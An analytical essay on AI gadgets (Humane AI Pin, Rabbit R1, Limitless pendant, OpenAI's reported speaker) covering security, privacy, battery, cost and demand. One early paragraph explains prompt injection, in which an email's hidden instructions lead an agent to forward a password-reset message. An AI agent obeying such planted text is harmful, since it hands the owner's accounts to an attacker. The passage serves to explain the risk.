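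The R1 also waited for its owner to press a button, but Rabbit was careless with its own code. In June 2024 Rabbitude, a group of programmers who had been taking apart the R1's software, announced that it had found access keys written directly into the code. A company uses such keys to identify itself to the outside services it pays for, and it should store them separately from its code. Rabbit's keys included those for the speech company ElevenLabs, Google Maps and Yelp. According to Rabbitude, anyone who had the keys could read every answer any R1 had ever given, alter the answers, or disable the devices. The group also accused Rabbit of knowing about the problem for a month without replacing the keys.

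Rabbit revoked the keys and said it knew of no leak of customer data. It later blamed an employee, whom it had dismissed, for passing the keys to the group. Even if that is true, Rabbit should not have stored the keys where one employee could copy them all. Its failure to keep its own credentials secret matters because many R1 owners had linked their Uber and DoorDash accounts to Rabbit.

The damage could have been worse if the R1 had been more capable. A device's old answers reveal a good deal about its owner, but a stranger who controls an agent can send emails and spend money in the owner's name. The attacker may not need a stolen key. Agents read whatever arrives in an inbox, so a criminal can send an email with hidden instructions, such as to forward a password reset message, and hope the agent follows them. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and no company has found a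 complete defence. Asking the user to approve each purchase limits the harm, which is another reason to be wary of removing that step to make a speaker more convenient.

OpenAI's device would hold more information than either of the 2024 products. According to Horne, who relays Bloomberg's report, it would use its camera and the owner's emails, and try to anticipate what the owner needs. The Pin and the R1 gathered information when someone pressed a button. A device can't anticipate needs that way, so OpenAI's would presumably have to collect information before anyone asks it to. It would also collect information from people who haven't agreed to it, such as guests, children and whoever wrote the emails.

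Robert Brunner founded Apple's industrial design group and hired Jony Ive there. His studio later designed the Limitless Pin, a wearable that recorded its owner's conversations all day so that an AI could search and summarise them. *The Man Who Hired Jony Ive Has a Warning* (Dragffy, 2026) quotes him on what went wrong: "The fundamental issue is nobody wants to be recorded." The Limitless Pin had a light too, but Brunner said that people who saw it still wondered how someone might use the recording against them. Meta bought Limitless in December 2025 and stopped selling the device to new customers.

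Brunner warns more broadly that AI hardware companies are copying a business model that treats people as a source of data and advertising revenue. He expects the next great technology companies to be those that people trust "with their lives, not just their data". He has a commercial interest in this argument, since his new start-up, Object, is meant to offer a more respectful kind of AI device. Dragffy, who co-hosts the podcast on which Brunner spoke, goes further and blames the failure of the Pin and the R1 on a lack of trust. That doesn't fit the reviews. Reviewers complained mostly that the devices were slow, inaccurate and unable to do much, and people had little chance to worry about what the Pin might learn about them over the years.

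The warning applies more to a device that works, because its owner would have reason to give it access to more accounts and would then have more to lose from a leak or a conflict of interest. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of the transactions it handles, which could give Meta a reason to favour some shops. OpenAI is taking no cut of purchases for now, according to Constantin. If that changes, someone who hears a single recommendation from a speaker will find it hard to tell whether the agent chose the best option or the one most profitable for OpenAI.

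Brunner also proposes judging whether AI improves a product by whether people need fewer steps to get something done. A speaker would pass if it reordered coffee after one sentence, but not if its owner had to connect an email account, review the permissions, ask for the coffee and then approve the payment on a phone. OpenAI could shorten the process by removing some of the checks, but those checks also protect the owner from a wrong order or a malicious email. The company has not said which checks its device will keep, how long it will store what the camera records, or whether owners will be able to cover the lens.

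## Battery, heat, connection and cost

A camera that stays on all day needs continuous power. AI models have improved a lot since 2024, but they run in data centres, so the improvement does little for the device's battery. The Pin's and the R1's power problems are therefore still relevant to anything worn or carried, though much less so to a speaker that sits near a socket.

### The limits of a small battery

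A device's running time in hours is roughly the energy in its battery, in watt-hours, divided by the power it draws, in watts. The Pin's internal battery held 1.087 watt-hours, according to Wccftech's *Rabbit R1 And Humane AI Pin Teardown*. The R1's held 3.45, according to iFixit's *Rabbit R1 and Humane AI Pin Teardown*. Lee, Alan and colleagues, who work on smart glasses at Meta, estimate in *Full System Architecture Modeling for Wearable Egocentric Contextual AI* (2025) that a typical phone battery holds about 10.

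*EventHOI* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures how much power a small circuit board, similar to those in home-made smart glasses, uses as its parts are switched on. The last column of the table applies these figures to a battery the size of the Pin's.

| What is on | Power | Running time on their battery | Running time on a Pin-sized battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (idle) | 0.1 W | 7.5 hours | 10.9 hours |
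| Bluetooth | 0.15 W | 5 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Camera | 0.7 W | 1.1 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Camera and Wi-Fi | 1.1 W | 0.7 hours | 1 hour |

The Pin also had to power a projector, a loudspeaker and a mobile radio. A device can still last for hours if it uses its most demanding parts only briefly. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes an ear-worn prototype that would empty its battery in 25 to 30 minutes if it answered questions about camera images non-stop. Real questions take a few seconds each, so the prototype used more energy waiting for its wake word than answering. Humane avoided that drain by making wearers press the Pin, but a device that watches and listens all day can't avoid it.

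Nearly all the power a device draws ends up as heat. Lee and colleagues put the comfortable limit for glasses at about 40°C where they touch the skin, which allows a sustained 1 to 2 watts. A bigger battery adds weight without raising that power limit. Lee and colleagues allow about 10 grams for the battery, enough for 3 watt-hours, so the glasses can average only 0.2 watts over 15 hours. The camera set-up in the table draws more than three times that.

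In their simulation, Meta's research glasses also exceeded the target, and no single part was responsible. Even huge improvements to the two parts that drew the most power would have cut total power by a factor of only about 1.6. The chest is less sensitive than the nose or temples, so a pin might be able to run slightly hotter, but its designers face the same trade-off.

### The Pin's heat and its spare batteries

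Wong's Pin overheated at least a dozen times in just over a week and sometimes took a few minutes to cool before it worked again. Even in normal use, Wong occasionally took it off because it felt too warm through a T-shirt. Pierce, in the review that Siegler quotes, got overheating warnings after a couple of minutes' use, even in New York at 40°F (about 4°C), so warm weather can't have been the main cause. Nover reports in *Let's 'pin' it on technical problems* that a *New York Times* reviewer's Pin shut down during a photo shoot.

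Bethany Bongiorno, Humane's co-founder, told Pierce that heavy use or a bad signal could make the Pin warm. She told Wong that Humane could adjust how it managed heat in later updates. Wong doubted that this would help much, but it seems to have helped a good deal. After a later update, Inverse reported that the Pin no longer got hot at random, but only when the projector had been on for too long. Some of the overheating was therefore a software fault that Humane could have fixed before launch. The projector's heat was harder to fix. Its laser emitted at most 25 milliwatts of light, according to iFixit's *Humane AI Pin Chip ID*, so most of the heat probably came from the electronics that found the wearer's hand and drew the image.

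The Pin ran for four to five hours on its internal battery and eight to nine with a "Battery Booster", a magnetic battery worn on the inside of the clothes. Humane supplied two boosters, so someone who swapped them could get through a long day. Reviewers in ZDNET's roundup liked this system, and one called it among the best ideas in the product. But removing the booster locked the Pin, so the wearer had to re-enter the passcode by hand gesture after each swap. The booster was also warm and sat under the shirt, sometimes right against the skin.

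Those running times were unreliable. Marques Brownlee once drained a booster in two hours of very light use, though at other times the Pin lasted far longer, according to Gizmodo. Pierce left a fully charged Pin and booster in a backpack, and both were dead five hours later. Emptying even the internal battery in five hours takes more than 0.2 watts, which is at least twice what Zhang and colleagues' board used when idle and too much for an idle device of any size.

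Humane also supplied a desk charger, and the Pin could answer questions while sitting on it. Used that way, it worked as a small plugged-in speaker with a camera, much like the product OpenAI is reportedly making.

### The charging case

Humane sold an egg-shaped case with its own lithium battery for charging the Pin on the move. BGR's *Is The Humane Ai Pin About To Be Hit With A Recall?* reported that the company first told owners to stop using the case immediately because of a fire risk.

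The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a formal recall of about 10,500 Ai Pin charge cases on 31 October 2024 (CPSC, *Humane Recalls Charge Case Accessory for Ai Pin*, 2024). One case had overheated and melted while charging, but nobody had reported an injury or damage to property. The recall did not include the Pin or its boosters. Owners could choose a replacement or a refund, which was $149 for a case bought separately and $129 for one that came with a Pin, according to SVC Online. Humane blamed its battery supplier for not meeting Humane's quality standards.

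In June 2025 the CPSC updated the notice to say that Humane had gone out of business and the remedy was no longer available. The CPSC told people to stop using the case and dispose of it as hazardous battery waste.

Any device with a lithium battery can have a faulty cell, including a rechargeable speaker, so such a fault is little evidence of a problem with wearables in particular. OpenAI has far more money than Humane had and is more likely to still be in business to pay refunds, but it is also new to making household electronics and will depend on its suppliers as Humane did.

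### The R1's battery

The R1's internal battery held about three times as much energy as the Pin's, but it also had to power a touchscreen. At launch its charge dropped "by the minute", according to SmartPlanet's *Rabbit's first R1 software update fixed my biggest problem*. In the thread *Battery Drain when on standby* on Rabbit's forum, one owner reported that the battery was almost empty after two days without use. Another reported that the charge fell from 93 to 89 per cent in about three hours with the R1 switched off.

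Within about a week of the launch event, Rabbit's Jesse Lyu promised an update that would "significantly" improve the battery, according to The Shortcut's *Rabbit R1 update launches today to fix AI device complaints*. Rabbit said the update improved idle performance by up to five times. That would have helped most owners, since a gadget spends most of the day idle, but it didn't make the R1 last much longer in active use. Rabbit's support site now lists the battery life as more than four hours of continuous light use, such as asking questions, or two and a half hours of streaming music or recording speech.

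iFixit found room inside the case for a bigger battery and thought the R1 needed one. The R1 weighs about twice as much as the Pin and a booster together, but people carry it in a pocket or a hand, where a few more grams would hardly matter. Rabbit had more freedom to fix its battery problem than Humane did.

### A mobile line, a phone or home Wi-Fi

The Pin connected to the cloud over Wi-Fi or its own mobile line, while the R1 used Wi-Fi or a SIM card that its owner supplied. TechRadar's *Humane AI Pin review roundup* lists "Can't connect to your phone" among the Pin's faults. This is a fair criticism because nearly every buyer already carried a phone with a larger battery and a data plan.

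| Connection | Effect on price | Effect on delay | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own mobile line | The owner pays for a second line | Varies with the signal | Works anywhere with coverage |
| Through a phone | Uses the phone's existing plan | Adds a short-range link, slow for pictures | The phone must be nearby and charged |
| Home Wi-Fi | Uses the home's existing broadband | Usually steady | Works only at home |

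A mobile line drains the battery as well as costing money. When Apple first put a mobile radio in its watch in 2017, it promised up to three hours of calls through a nearby iPhone but only "over 1 hour" on the watch's own connection, 9to5Mac reported. Watches have improved since, but Apple still relies on the phone in its tests. The Apple Watch Ultra 4 was connected to an iPhone by Bluetooth for 68 hours of an 84-hour test in low-power mode in 2026. Rabbit also tells R1 owners that using a SIM card drains the battery faster than strong Wi-Fi.

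Bongiorno told Wong that a poor LTE or Wi-Fi signal could also make the Pin answer badly or not at all. Wearers took the Pin into subways and shops, so this was bound to happen often.

Connecting through a phone works well for speech. Zhang and colleagues found that a Bluetooth link from glasses to an iPhone could be as slow as 0.3 megabits a second, but compressed speech needs less than half of that. At 0.3 megabits a second, a reasonably clear still picture of about 0.35 megabits would take a little over a second to send, which would add noticeably to users' existing waits. Ordinary video needs 2 to 5 megabits a second, too much for such a slow link. A pendant that mostly listened could save a lot of power by relying on a phone, while one that streamed video would need its own Wi-Fi or mobile connection.

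### What two years would cost

The Pin cost $699 at launch, or about $800 in a polished finish. Owners also had to pay $24 a month for a subscription that covered the mobile line, the AI models and online storage. Humane later lowered the starting price to $499 but kept the subscription. Siegler thought the company could have charged less from the start by leaving out the projector.

| Device | Purchase price | Monthly fee | Total over 24 months |
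|---|---|---|---|
| AI Pin at launch | $699 | $24, required | $1,275 |
| AI Pin at its later price | $499 | $24, required | $1,075 |
| R1 | $199 | None required | $199 |
| R1 with Rabbit's cheapest OS3 plan | $199 | $20, optional | $679 |
| OpenAI's speaker, if it needs no subscription | $300 to $400 (Bloomberg's report) | None (assumed) | $300 to $400 |
| OpenAI's speaker, if it needs a $20 ChatGPT plan | $300 to $400 (Bloomberg's report) | $20 (assumed) | $780 to $880 |

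The Pin's fee included mobile data, whereas R1 owners have to pay separately for a connection away from Wi-Fi or share their phone's. This narrows the difference in cost, but the Pin was still much more expensive. No Pin owner got two years of service. Someone who received a Pin in April 2024 and paid the list price would have spent roughly $950 by the time Humane switched it off, or about $90 for each month of use.

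The $199 R1 may not last two full years on its original battery. iFixit's *Rabbit R1 and Humane AI Pin* reports that the battery is rated for 500 charges before its capacity falls to about 80 per cent. An owner who used a full charge every day would reach that point in around 16 months. Replacing the battery voids the warranty.

OpenAI has not announced a price or said whether its speaker will require a subscription. If it does, two years of the subscription would cost more than the speaker. But the most likely first customers already pay for ChatGPT, whereas Humane had no existing subscribers to sell to. Those customers would pay nothing extra for a subscription if their current plan covered the device.

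OpenAI's speaker would be far cheaper than the Pin, but the comparison makes it look like better value than it is, because the Pin's price had to cover a tiny projector and a mobile radio. TechSpot calls OpenAI's product an expensive smart speaker even at the reported price, and says buyers would expect its high-quality metal body and premium look for that money.

### A speaker at home, a pendant outdoors

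Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker*, relays Bloomberg's July description, which doesn't include a battery life. The speaker could run down fairly quickly away from its charger. A phone-sized battery of 10 watt-hours would run the camera and Wi-Fi in Zhang and colleagues' set-up for about nine hours, and a household speaker also has to play music and move its parts. But an owner can leave it plugged in most of the time and carry it to the bathroom or the garden for an hour. It needs no mobile plan, and because nobody wears it, heat is less of a problem and a few extra grams of battery make no difference.

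Those advantages would disappear if OpenAI later sold a pendant. Tony Fadell argues that AI companies need hardware to learn about their users' surroundings. His argument applies best to a device people wear all day, which is also the hardest kind to power. Newer hardware has not solved this problem. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) describes battery capacity, heat, connectivity and weight as "tightly coupled", so that improving one tends to make another worse. Zhang and colleagues note that Ray-Ban Meta glasses limit each video clip to three minutes, partly because they overheat.

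Zhang and colleagues built prototype glasses that avoid part of the problem. The main camera stays off until a much simpler sensor, which draws less than 0.01 watts, detects that the wearer's hands have started doing something. The camera then takes pictures, which the glasses crop and compress enough to send over Bluetooth. This used about a sixth of the power of continuous recording, and the AI recognised what people were doing almost as well. A pendant built this way could detect its wearer taking a pill or putting down keys, but it would miss anything that didn't involve the wearer's hands, such as a sign showing that a train had changed platforms.

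## What sales, returns and use say about demand

The Humane AI Pin and Rabbit R1 worked so badly that their failure is weak evidence about demand for a better device. Commentators still often cite the sales of these 2024 products as proof that few people want a dedicated AI gadget. Humane's sales were dismal, but the best-known figure about use of the R1 began as a misquotation. Smart speakers and AI glasses, which have sold in the millions, are a better guide to demand, though people may have bought them mainly for features that don't need generative AI.

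### Humane's returns

Humane hoped to ship about 100,000 Pins in the first year. By August 2024 it had shipped around 10,000 Pins and accessories, according to The Verge's *Humane’s daily returns are outpacing sales*, which drew on internal sales data. Customers had cancelled another 1,000 or so purchases before they shipped. Between May and August, people returned more Pins than they bought, and the number in customers' hands fell from around 8,000 in June to closer to 7,000 in August. A Humane spokesperson told the site that its report contained inaccuracies, "including the financial data", but would not say what they were.

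The share of buyers who returned their Pins is less certain than some coverage implied. Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins faster than the company can sell* reported 10,000 sold and 3,000 returned. But the 10,000 included accessories, so Humane must have shipped fewer Pins. The dollar value of the returns also suggests that there were fewer than 3,000. The Verge put it at more than $1 million, out of just over $9 million in sales. At $699 each, 3,000 Pins would have been worth $2.1 million, while $1 million is the price of about 1,400. If 7,000 buyers kept their Pins and 1,400 sent them back, one buyer in six returned the product, compared with three in ten on Engadget's figures.

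Returns cost Humane more than they cost most manufacturers because it couldn't resell returned Pins. A limitation involving T-Mobile prevented the company from assigning them to new customers. Fortune (2025) reported that Humane cut the price by $200 in October 2024 to attract buyers. The recall that month covered about 10,500 charging cases. This figure is a rough check on the leaked data and is consistent with sales in the thousands.

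### The R1's orders and a misquoted figure

Rabbit had a much better start. It would have been happy to sell 500 devices on launch day, and it sold 10,000 in 24 hours, according to TweakTown's *Rabbit sells more than 10,000 units*. Pre-orders had reached 100,000 by the time Inverse interviewed Jesse Lyu around the launch. In June 2024 Rabbit said it had sold 130,000, according to tech360.tv's *Rabbit Sells 130,000 R1 Units, Claims Early Bugs are Mostly Fixed* (2024). At $199 each, those sales would have brought in about $26 million, nearly three times Humane's total.

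Lyu said he meant that 5,000 people were using the R1 at the same moment, according to a correction that Davis added to *Only 5,000 people are using the Rabbit R1 at any given time* on 7 October 2024. Critics remember the figure from September, when the magazine *Fast Company* misquoted him as saying that 5,000 people used the device daily, which would have been only 5 per cent of the 100,000 buyers he mentioned. The number of daily users would normally be much higher than the number at any one moment, because different people use a device at different times of day.

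Taken literally, though, the corrected figure implies implausibly heavy use for a device whose battery lasts about four hours in light use and which reviewers could hardly get to work. If 5,000 people were using an R1 at every moment, their combined use would be 120,000 hours a day. That is an average of 72 minutes for each of the 100,000 buyers, including those who had stopped using it. Lyu may have been describing the busiest moment of the day, or counting every R1 that was switched on and connected. Either way, the figure can't be converted into a number of daily users.

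Lyu had also said in June that use of the R1 was doubling every two weeks. At that rate, use would have grown 128-fold by late September, so 5,000 concurrent users then would mean there were about 40 in June, when Rabbit had already sold 130,000 devices. Either the growth stopped soon after Lyu described it, or he was measuring something else, such as the number of requests.

| Figure | Date | Source | Caution |
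|---|---|---|---|
| Target of about 100,000 Pins in a year | Before launch | The Verge | From an unnamed person who knew the plan |
| About 10,000 Pins and accessories shipped | August 2024 | The Verge | Humane disputed the data |
| More Pins returned than bought | May to August 2024 | The Verge | Humane disputed the data |
| About 7,000 Pins still with customers | August 2024 | The Verge | From an unnamed person with knowledge of the data |
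| 10,000 R1s sold in a day | January 2024 | TweakTown | Rabbit's own figure, before anyone had received one |
| 130,000 R1s sold | June 2024 | tech360.tv | Rabbit's own figure, higher than the 100,000 Lyu gave in September |
| 5,000 people using an R1 at one time | September 2024 | Davis | Not daily users, and unclear how Rabbit counted |

### Curiosity and need

People who ordered an R1 in January 2024 had seen a presentation, but no independent reviewer had tested the device. They were paying to find out whether it could do what Lyu had shown, and at $199 with no subscription, many people could afford to. Early orders therefore depend on how exciting a product's promise is and how little it costs to try. The Pin cost more than three times as much and required a monthly fee, which may be one reason it sold far fewer units, although the two products differed in many other ways.

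Once people own the device, they know what it does, and each time they want a song or an answer, they choose between it and their phone. Novelty can explain a few weeks of use, but someone who still uses the device after six months is probably getting something from it that their phone doesn't provide as easily. Returns are less informative. A customer who returns the device has clearly decided that it isn't worth the price, but one who keeps it may simply have missed the deadline. For the Pin, the number of people still paying $24 a month would have been a better measure of need than the number of Pins shipped.

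Continued use shows that a product meets a need, but disuse is harder to interpret. A cook who wants a kitchen assistant will give up on one that gets answers wrong, and someone who never wanted an assistant will give up on it too. The two look identical in the maker's data. Much of the disagreement in 2026 is about which of these people the typical Pin or R1 owner was.

### Fadell on need and trust

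Tony Fadell thinks that the R1, the Pin and the Limitless pendant did not meet a real need. He showed slides of all three at MIT Future Fest, a technology festival that ran from 30 September to 4 October 2026, and said that he had turned down requests for help from all three companies. In his view, technology enthusiasts found the devices interesting, while other people thought they were cool but saw no place for them in their own lives. RFID世界网's *iPod之父：为什么我认为苹果依然会引领AI硬件时代？* (2026), a Chinese account based on TechCrunch's report, says that all three devices have been discontinued, but the R1 has not.

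Fadell had already expressed similar doubts about the Pin and AI pendants in January, according to *Tony Fadell Slams 'AI-First' Hype, Calls Apple Vision Pro an 'Abject Failure'* (Levytam, 2026).

Another explanation is that the products were poor, as Jony Ive said in remarks that Lawler reported. An R1 owner who got the forecast for the wrong state could not learn whether a device that gave the right one would be useful. Fadell's observation that ordinary people saw no place for these gadgets fits both his explanation and Ive's. If Fadell did turn the companies down before their products failed, he deserves some credit for foresight. But he may have had other reasons for refusing, and so far the only account of it is his own.

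Fadell's second argument concerned the personal assistants that these devices were supposed to imitate. He estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of people have ever had one. That is about 800,000 people worldwide, which seems too low if it includes everyone who has had a secretary, but he is surely right that most people have never had an assistant. Founders who promise everyone an assistant tend to have one already. Fadell said it took him years to learn to use an assistant well, and that only after that did he trust one with his most sensitive information and dealings with his bank. IT之家's *iPod之父”法德尔分析Rabbit R1等初代AI设备为何失败* (2026), another Chinese account of the talk, adds that winning people's trust now seems harder for an AI than for a person, and mentions serious security flaws that experts had found in Meta's agent Muse.

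Since the R1 came out, hundreds of millions of people have had some practice asking an AI for help in their private lives, even if they have never had a human assistant. By July 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's adults, according to *Qwen pilots new attention mechanisms*, a news digest from DeepLearning.AI. About 70 per cent of their use was unrelated to work.

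Still, asking for a recipe takes much less trust than handing over a bank login, so Fadell's argument is stronger against a device meant mainly to run errands than against one that mostly plays music and answers questions. If trust takes years to develop, demand for help with errands would also grow slowly. OpenAI could sell few devices at first, or sell many that owners use only for simple things, and still be right about what people will eventually want.

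Fadell suggested that Apple might be the only company that can earn this trust, because it controls its own hardware and chips, although it lacks some of the AI. He also expects successful agents to run on the device and keep sensitive data out of data centres. Dots already run in the cloud for paying customers, so agents evidently do not need to run on the device to find their first users. Running on the device may matter more to the cautious majority he has in mind.

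### Ulanoff on a speaker "nobody wants"

After Bloomberg described OpenAI's speaker in July, TechRadar editor Lance Ulanoff dismissed it as one that "nobody wants". In *Relax, Apple, OpenAI and its rumored AI smart speaker plans*, he argued that shops already sell too many smart speakers, and that people use them to play music, ask the occasional simple question and control other devices in the home, and want nothing more from them.

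His reasons don't fully support his claim that nobody wants the speaker, since he also says that people like and use the ones they have. He shows only that OpenAI may struggle to sell a speaker for more than $300 to people who are content with a cheaper one, and even that depends on the new speaker not being much better.

The best counterargument is that people use their speakers for little because the speakers have been able to do little. The Alexa users Long and Chilton interviewed believed it had useful features they had not managed to find. Models have improved since then, and Techopedia reports that OpenAI expects its device to run GPT-Live, although OpenAI has not announced this. If talking to a speaker becomes as easy as talking to a person, owners may find new uses for it.

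But Amazon and Google have already put generative AI into their speakers, and not everyone likes it. Gizmodo's review of the Google Home Speaker called it "a faster way of being frustrated". Barr (2026), in *OpenAI's Rumored Smart Speaker Sounds More Like a... Squirming AI Robot?*, links to that review and doubts that OpenAI's moving puck can sell people on AI hardware. One unhappy reviewer doesn't refute the idea that better models will create new habits, but confirming it would take evidence that owners of the updated speakers now use them for more than music and timers.

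Ulanoff also objects that a speaker with a camera and moving parts would make people uncomfortable. He has a security webcam at home that turns and tilts up to follow whoever walks past. His family hates it, and he sometimes comes home to find that someone has forced it to point downward.

This is only one family, but the story points to a problem that the Pin and the R1 didn't have. The owner of either device could decide alone whether to keep it. A home speaker affects everyone in the household, and one unhappy resident can turn it to the wall or demand that it go back to the shop. Residents might put up with more from a speaker that plays their music and answers their questions than from a webcam, which gives them little in return. They might also prefer a speaker that does both without a camera.

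### Ternus on the iPhone

John Ternus, who became Apple's chief executive on 1 September 2026, said at his first keynote that the iPhone is already the ideal AI device. He asked the audience to imagine designing one from scratch, and said it would need a constant connection, a decent display, good cameras and microphones, a long-lasting battery and the ability to work with other products. *Apple's ideal AI device turns out to be the iPhone* (Popa, 2026) recounts the speech and the reaction to it.

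The maker of any new gadget has to offer something that buyers can't get from a phone they already own, carry and keep charged. According to Stuff, failing to do so was the biggest problem with the 2024 devices, apart from the fact that they didn't work as advertised. Edwards raises the same concern about OpenAI's product. Sam Altman seemed to agree in 2024, when, according to GZERO Media's *Who needs an AI device?*, he said people probably didn't need a standalone device for AI. He was reportedly already discussing hardware with Ive at the time.

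Ternus is not an impartial judge. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg, whom Popa cites, wrote that Ternus could take no other position, because OpenAI was close to launching a computer built for AI and Apple had no revolutionary mobile product to compete with it. The list of requirements also includes a good display, which rules out a screenless device from the start.

Apple's plans are a stronger counterargument than Gurman's jibe. The company is developing a home hub that has a small, roughly square screen and can stand on a table or hang on a wall. Employees have been testing it in their homes, and Gurman reported in September that it could go on sale as early as October. Apple would have little reason to make the hub if it thought the iPhone met every need at home. Its interest supports the idea of a household AI device, but not of a screenless one.

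Apple is also adding AI features to products that people already wear. Wright (2026), in *Apple's Biggest AI Advantage*, mentions that the September event included a watch that can record its owner's conversations. Recording conversations was the main purpose of the Limitless pendant. Even if many people want this feature, a start-up that sells it as a separate gadget can lose them to the maker of a watch they were going to buy anyway.

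### How much two failures prove

Stephen Hackett, who writes and podcasts about Apple, made a more careful version of the argument in 2025. He wrote that the failure of the R1 and the Pin did not rule out a market for a screenless AI device, but that people really like their phones and nobody had yet succeeded with a product meant to compete with them. The point about phones is somewhat weaker now that OpenAI's first device looks more like a rival to Alexa than to the iPhone, as Wallace argued.

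A calculation shows why Hackett's first point is right. Suppose a company releases poor versions of 200 kinds of gadget, and people would want good versions of only 100 of them. If a poor product fails 90 per cent of the time when people want that kind of gadget, and always fails when they don't, then 190 products fail, and 90 of those are kinds that people want. Someone who began with even odds that demand existed, and then saw one poor product fail, should therefore lower the probability only from 50 to 47 per cent (90 ÷ 190).

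The table extends the example to several failures and to a good product. All the percentages are illustrative.

| What happens | Chance of this if demand exists | Probability of demand afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One poor product fails | 90% | 47% |
| Two poor products fail | 81% | 45% |
| Three poor products fail | 73% | 42% |
| One good product fails | 30% | 23% |

The failure of one good product would lower the probability as much as the failure of eleven or twelve poor ones. Even the small drop from 47 to 45 per cent is too large, because it treats the Pin and the R1 as independent tests. They reached buyers in the same month and depended on similar AI models, so whatever made one slow and inaccurate probably affected the other.

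Most new gadgets fail, so a sceptic might reasonably start with a 10 per cent chance that demand exists. The failure of two poor products, the Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1, would lower that to about 8 per cent. The sceptic's pessimism would therefore come almost entirely from the starting odds rather than from those two failures.

The 90 per cent figure is the most open to dispute. People who badly want something may put up with a flawed first version, which would make a failure stronger evidence of weak demand. If a poor product failed only 60 per cent of the time when demand existed, one failure would lower the probability of demand from 50 to 38 per cent, and two independent failures would lower it to 26 per cent.

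For the Pin, the higher figure seems closer to the truth. Humane gave early units to a small group that included investors, employees and the founders' parents and friends. The Verge reported that many of them raised concerns, and that one told customer support the device was "disorienting" and "frustrating". Strangers who had paid $699 were unlikely to be more forgiving than people who wished the company well, even if they liked the idea.

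It is also debatable whether the R1 failed. The software developer Manton Reece, who quoted Hackett's post, replied that the R1 had fallen short of expectations but that its makers were "still churning away". Gizmodo wrote in 2025 that Rabbit had so far "seemingly defied death" by continuing to improve the device. In the example above, a single success would prove that demand existed, because a product can succeed only if it does. Rabbit's survival doesn't show that people need the R1, though, because the company has raised new money and now sells agent software that customers can use without the device.

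### Smart speakers, glasses and the pendant

Products that work as advertised are a much better test of demand, and among these, smart speakers are the closest to what OpenAI reportedly plans. Surveys by Edison Research have found for several years that roughly a third of Americans own one. Many people are therefore willing to keep a voice-first device at home, and many of the available models have no screen.

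Making money from smart speakers has been much harder. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business, which also makes Kindles and Fire TV sticks, had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Amazon had sold Echo speakers cheaply in the hope that owners would use them to shop, but they mostly used them for free services such as alarms and weather forecasts, which fits Ulanoff's description. The Echo's popularity shows that there is demand at a low price, but it doesn't show whether many people would pay the reported price of OpenAI's device.

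Sales of AI glasses are more encouraging. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban glasses with Meta, said it had sold two million pairs between their launch in October 2023 and early 2025. It sold more than seven million pairs of Meta's glasses in 2025. In 2024, Davis dismissed the R1 but thought the Ray-Bans were a good argument for at least one kind of AI gadget.

But these sales don't measure demand for AI alone. Someone can buy the glasses as sunglasses with a camera and headphones, and never ask the assistant a question. The glasses also replace something many people already wear, so buyers don't have an extra object to carry. An Echo owner can use the speaker for years just to play music and set timers. The Pin offered much less to anyone who disliked its AI. It could make calls and take photos, but its owner's phone did both better.

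| Product | Use without generative AI | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo | Music, timers and control of home devices | Sold widely, but Amazon's devices business lost billions |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | Sunglasses, camera and headphones | Sold in the millions |
| AI Pin | Calls and photos | About 7,000 with customers in August 2024, shut down in 2025 |
| R1 | Very little | Rabbit reported 130,000 sold, and still sells it |
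| Limitless pendant | Recording conversations | Meta bought the company and stopped sales to new customers |
| OpenAI's reported speaker | Music and control of home devices | Not yet on sale |

The pattern favours OpenAI's speaker, which could be useful from the first day even to someone who doesn't care for its personality. However, the pattern rests on only a handful of products, and the successful ones also came from large companies with well-known brands and access to shops. The table therefore doesn't show how much of their success came from having a familiar use.

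The pendant adds little to the case against AI gadgets. Its sales ended after Meta took over the company that made it, which doesn't prove that they were weak. Meta may have wanted the company's engineers more than its product, much as HP took on Humane's staff but not the Pin. If sales were weak, Robert Brunner's view that nobody wants to be recorded would explain why.

Asking people whether they would like an OpenAI speaker would not settle the question either, because answering a survey costs nothing. The 100,000 people who ordered an R1 before launch had committed $199 each, and even their orders poorly predicted how useful they would find it.

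### OpenAI's users and money

OpenAI's supporters can also point out that it has far more customers and money than either start-up had. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's billion weekly users bought the speaker, OpenAI would sell a million, ten times what Humane hoped to sell in its first year. It can advertise the speaker in ChatGPT, and many users will trust the name.

If the first version of its device disappoints people, OpenAI can afford to make a second or try something else. Humane was gone within a year of the Pin's release. OpenAI paid $6.5 billion for Ive's start-up alone, and Ive has up to 20 different gadgets in mind, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Legendary Apple designer Jony Ive wants to fix our relationship*.

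Neither advantage creates a need for the product. Amazon also had money and hundreds of millions of customers, yet it sold speakers at a loss for years. OpenAI would have to sell about 22 million speakers at $300 to take in as much as it paid for io, before manufacturing costs.

OpenAI has so many customers that it could sell a great many devices to people who are merely curious. A million sales in the first few months would be weaker evidence of need than the same number from an unknown start-up. The share of first buyers who still talk to the speaker six months later would be more useful. If OpenAI sold a million and 10 per cent of buyers kept using them, it would have 100,000 regular users, fewer than the 120,000 for a product that sold 200,000 and kept 60 per cent of its buyers.

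OpenAI would also have to report what daily active users were doing with the device. An owner who asks it for a song every morning would count as one, though a much cheaper speaker could play the song.
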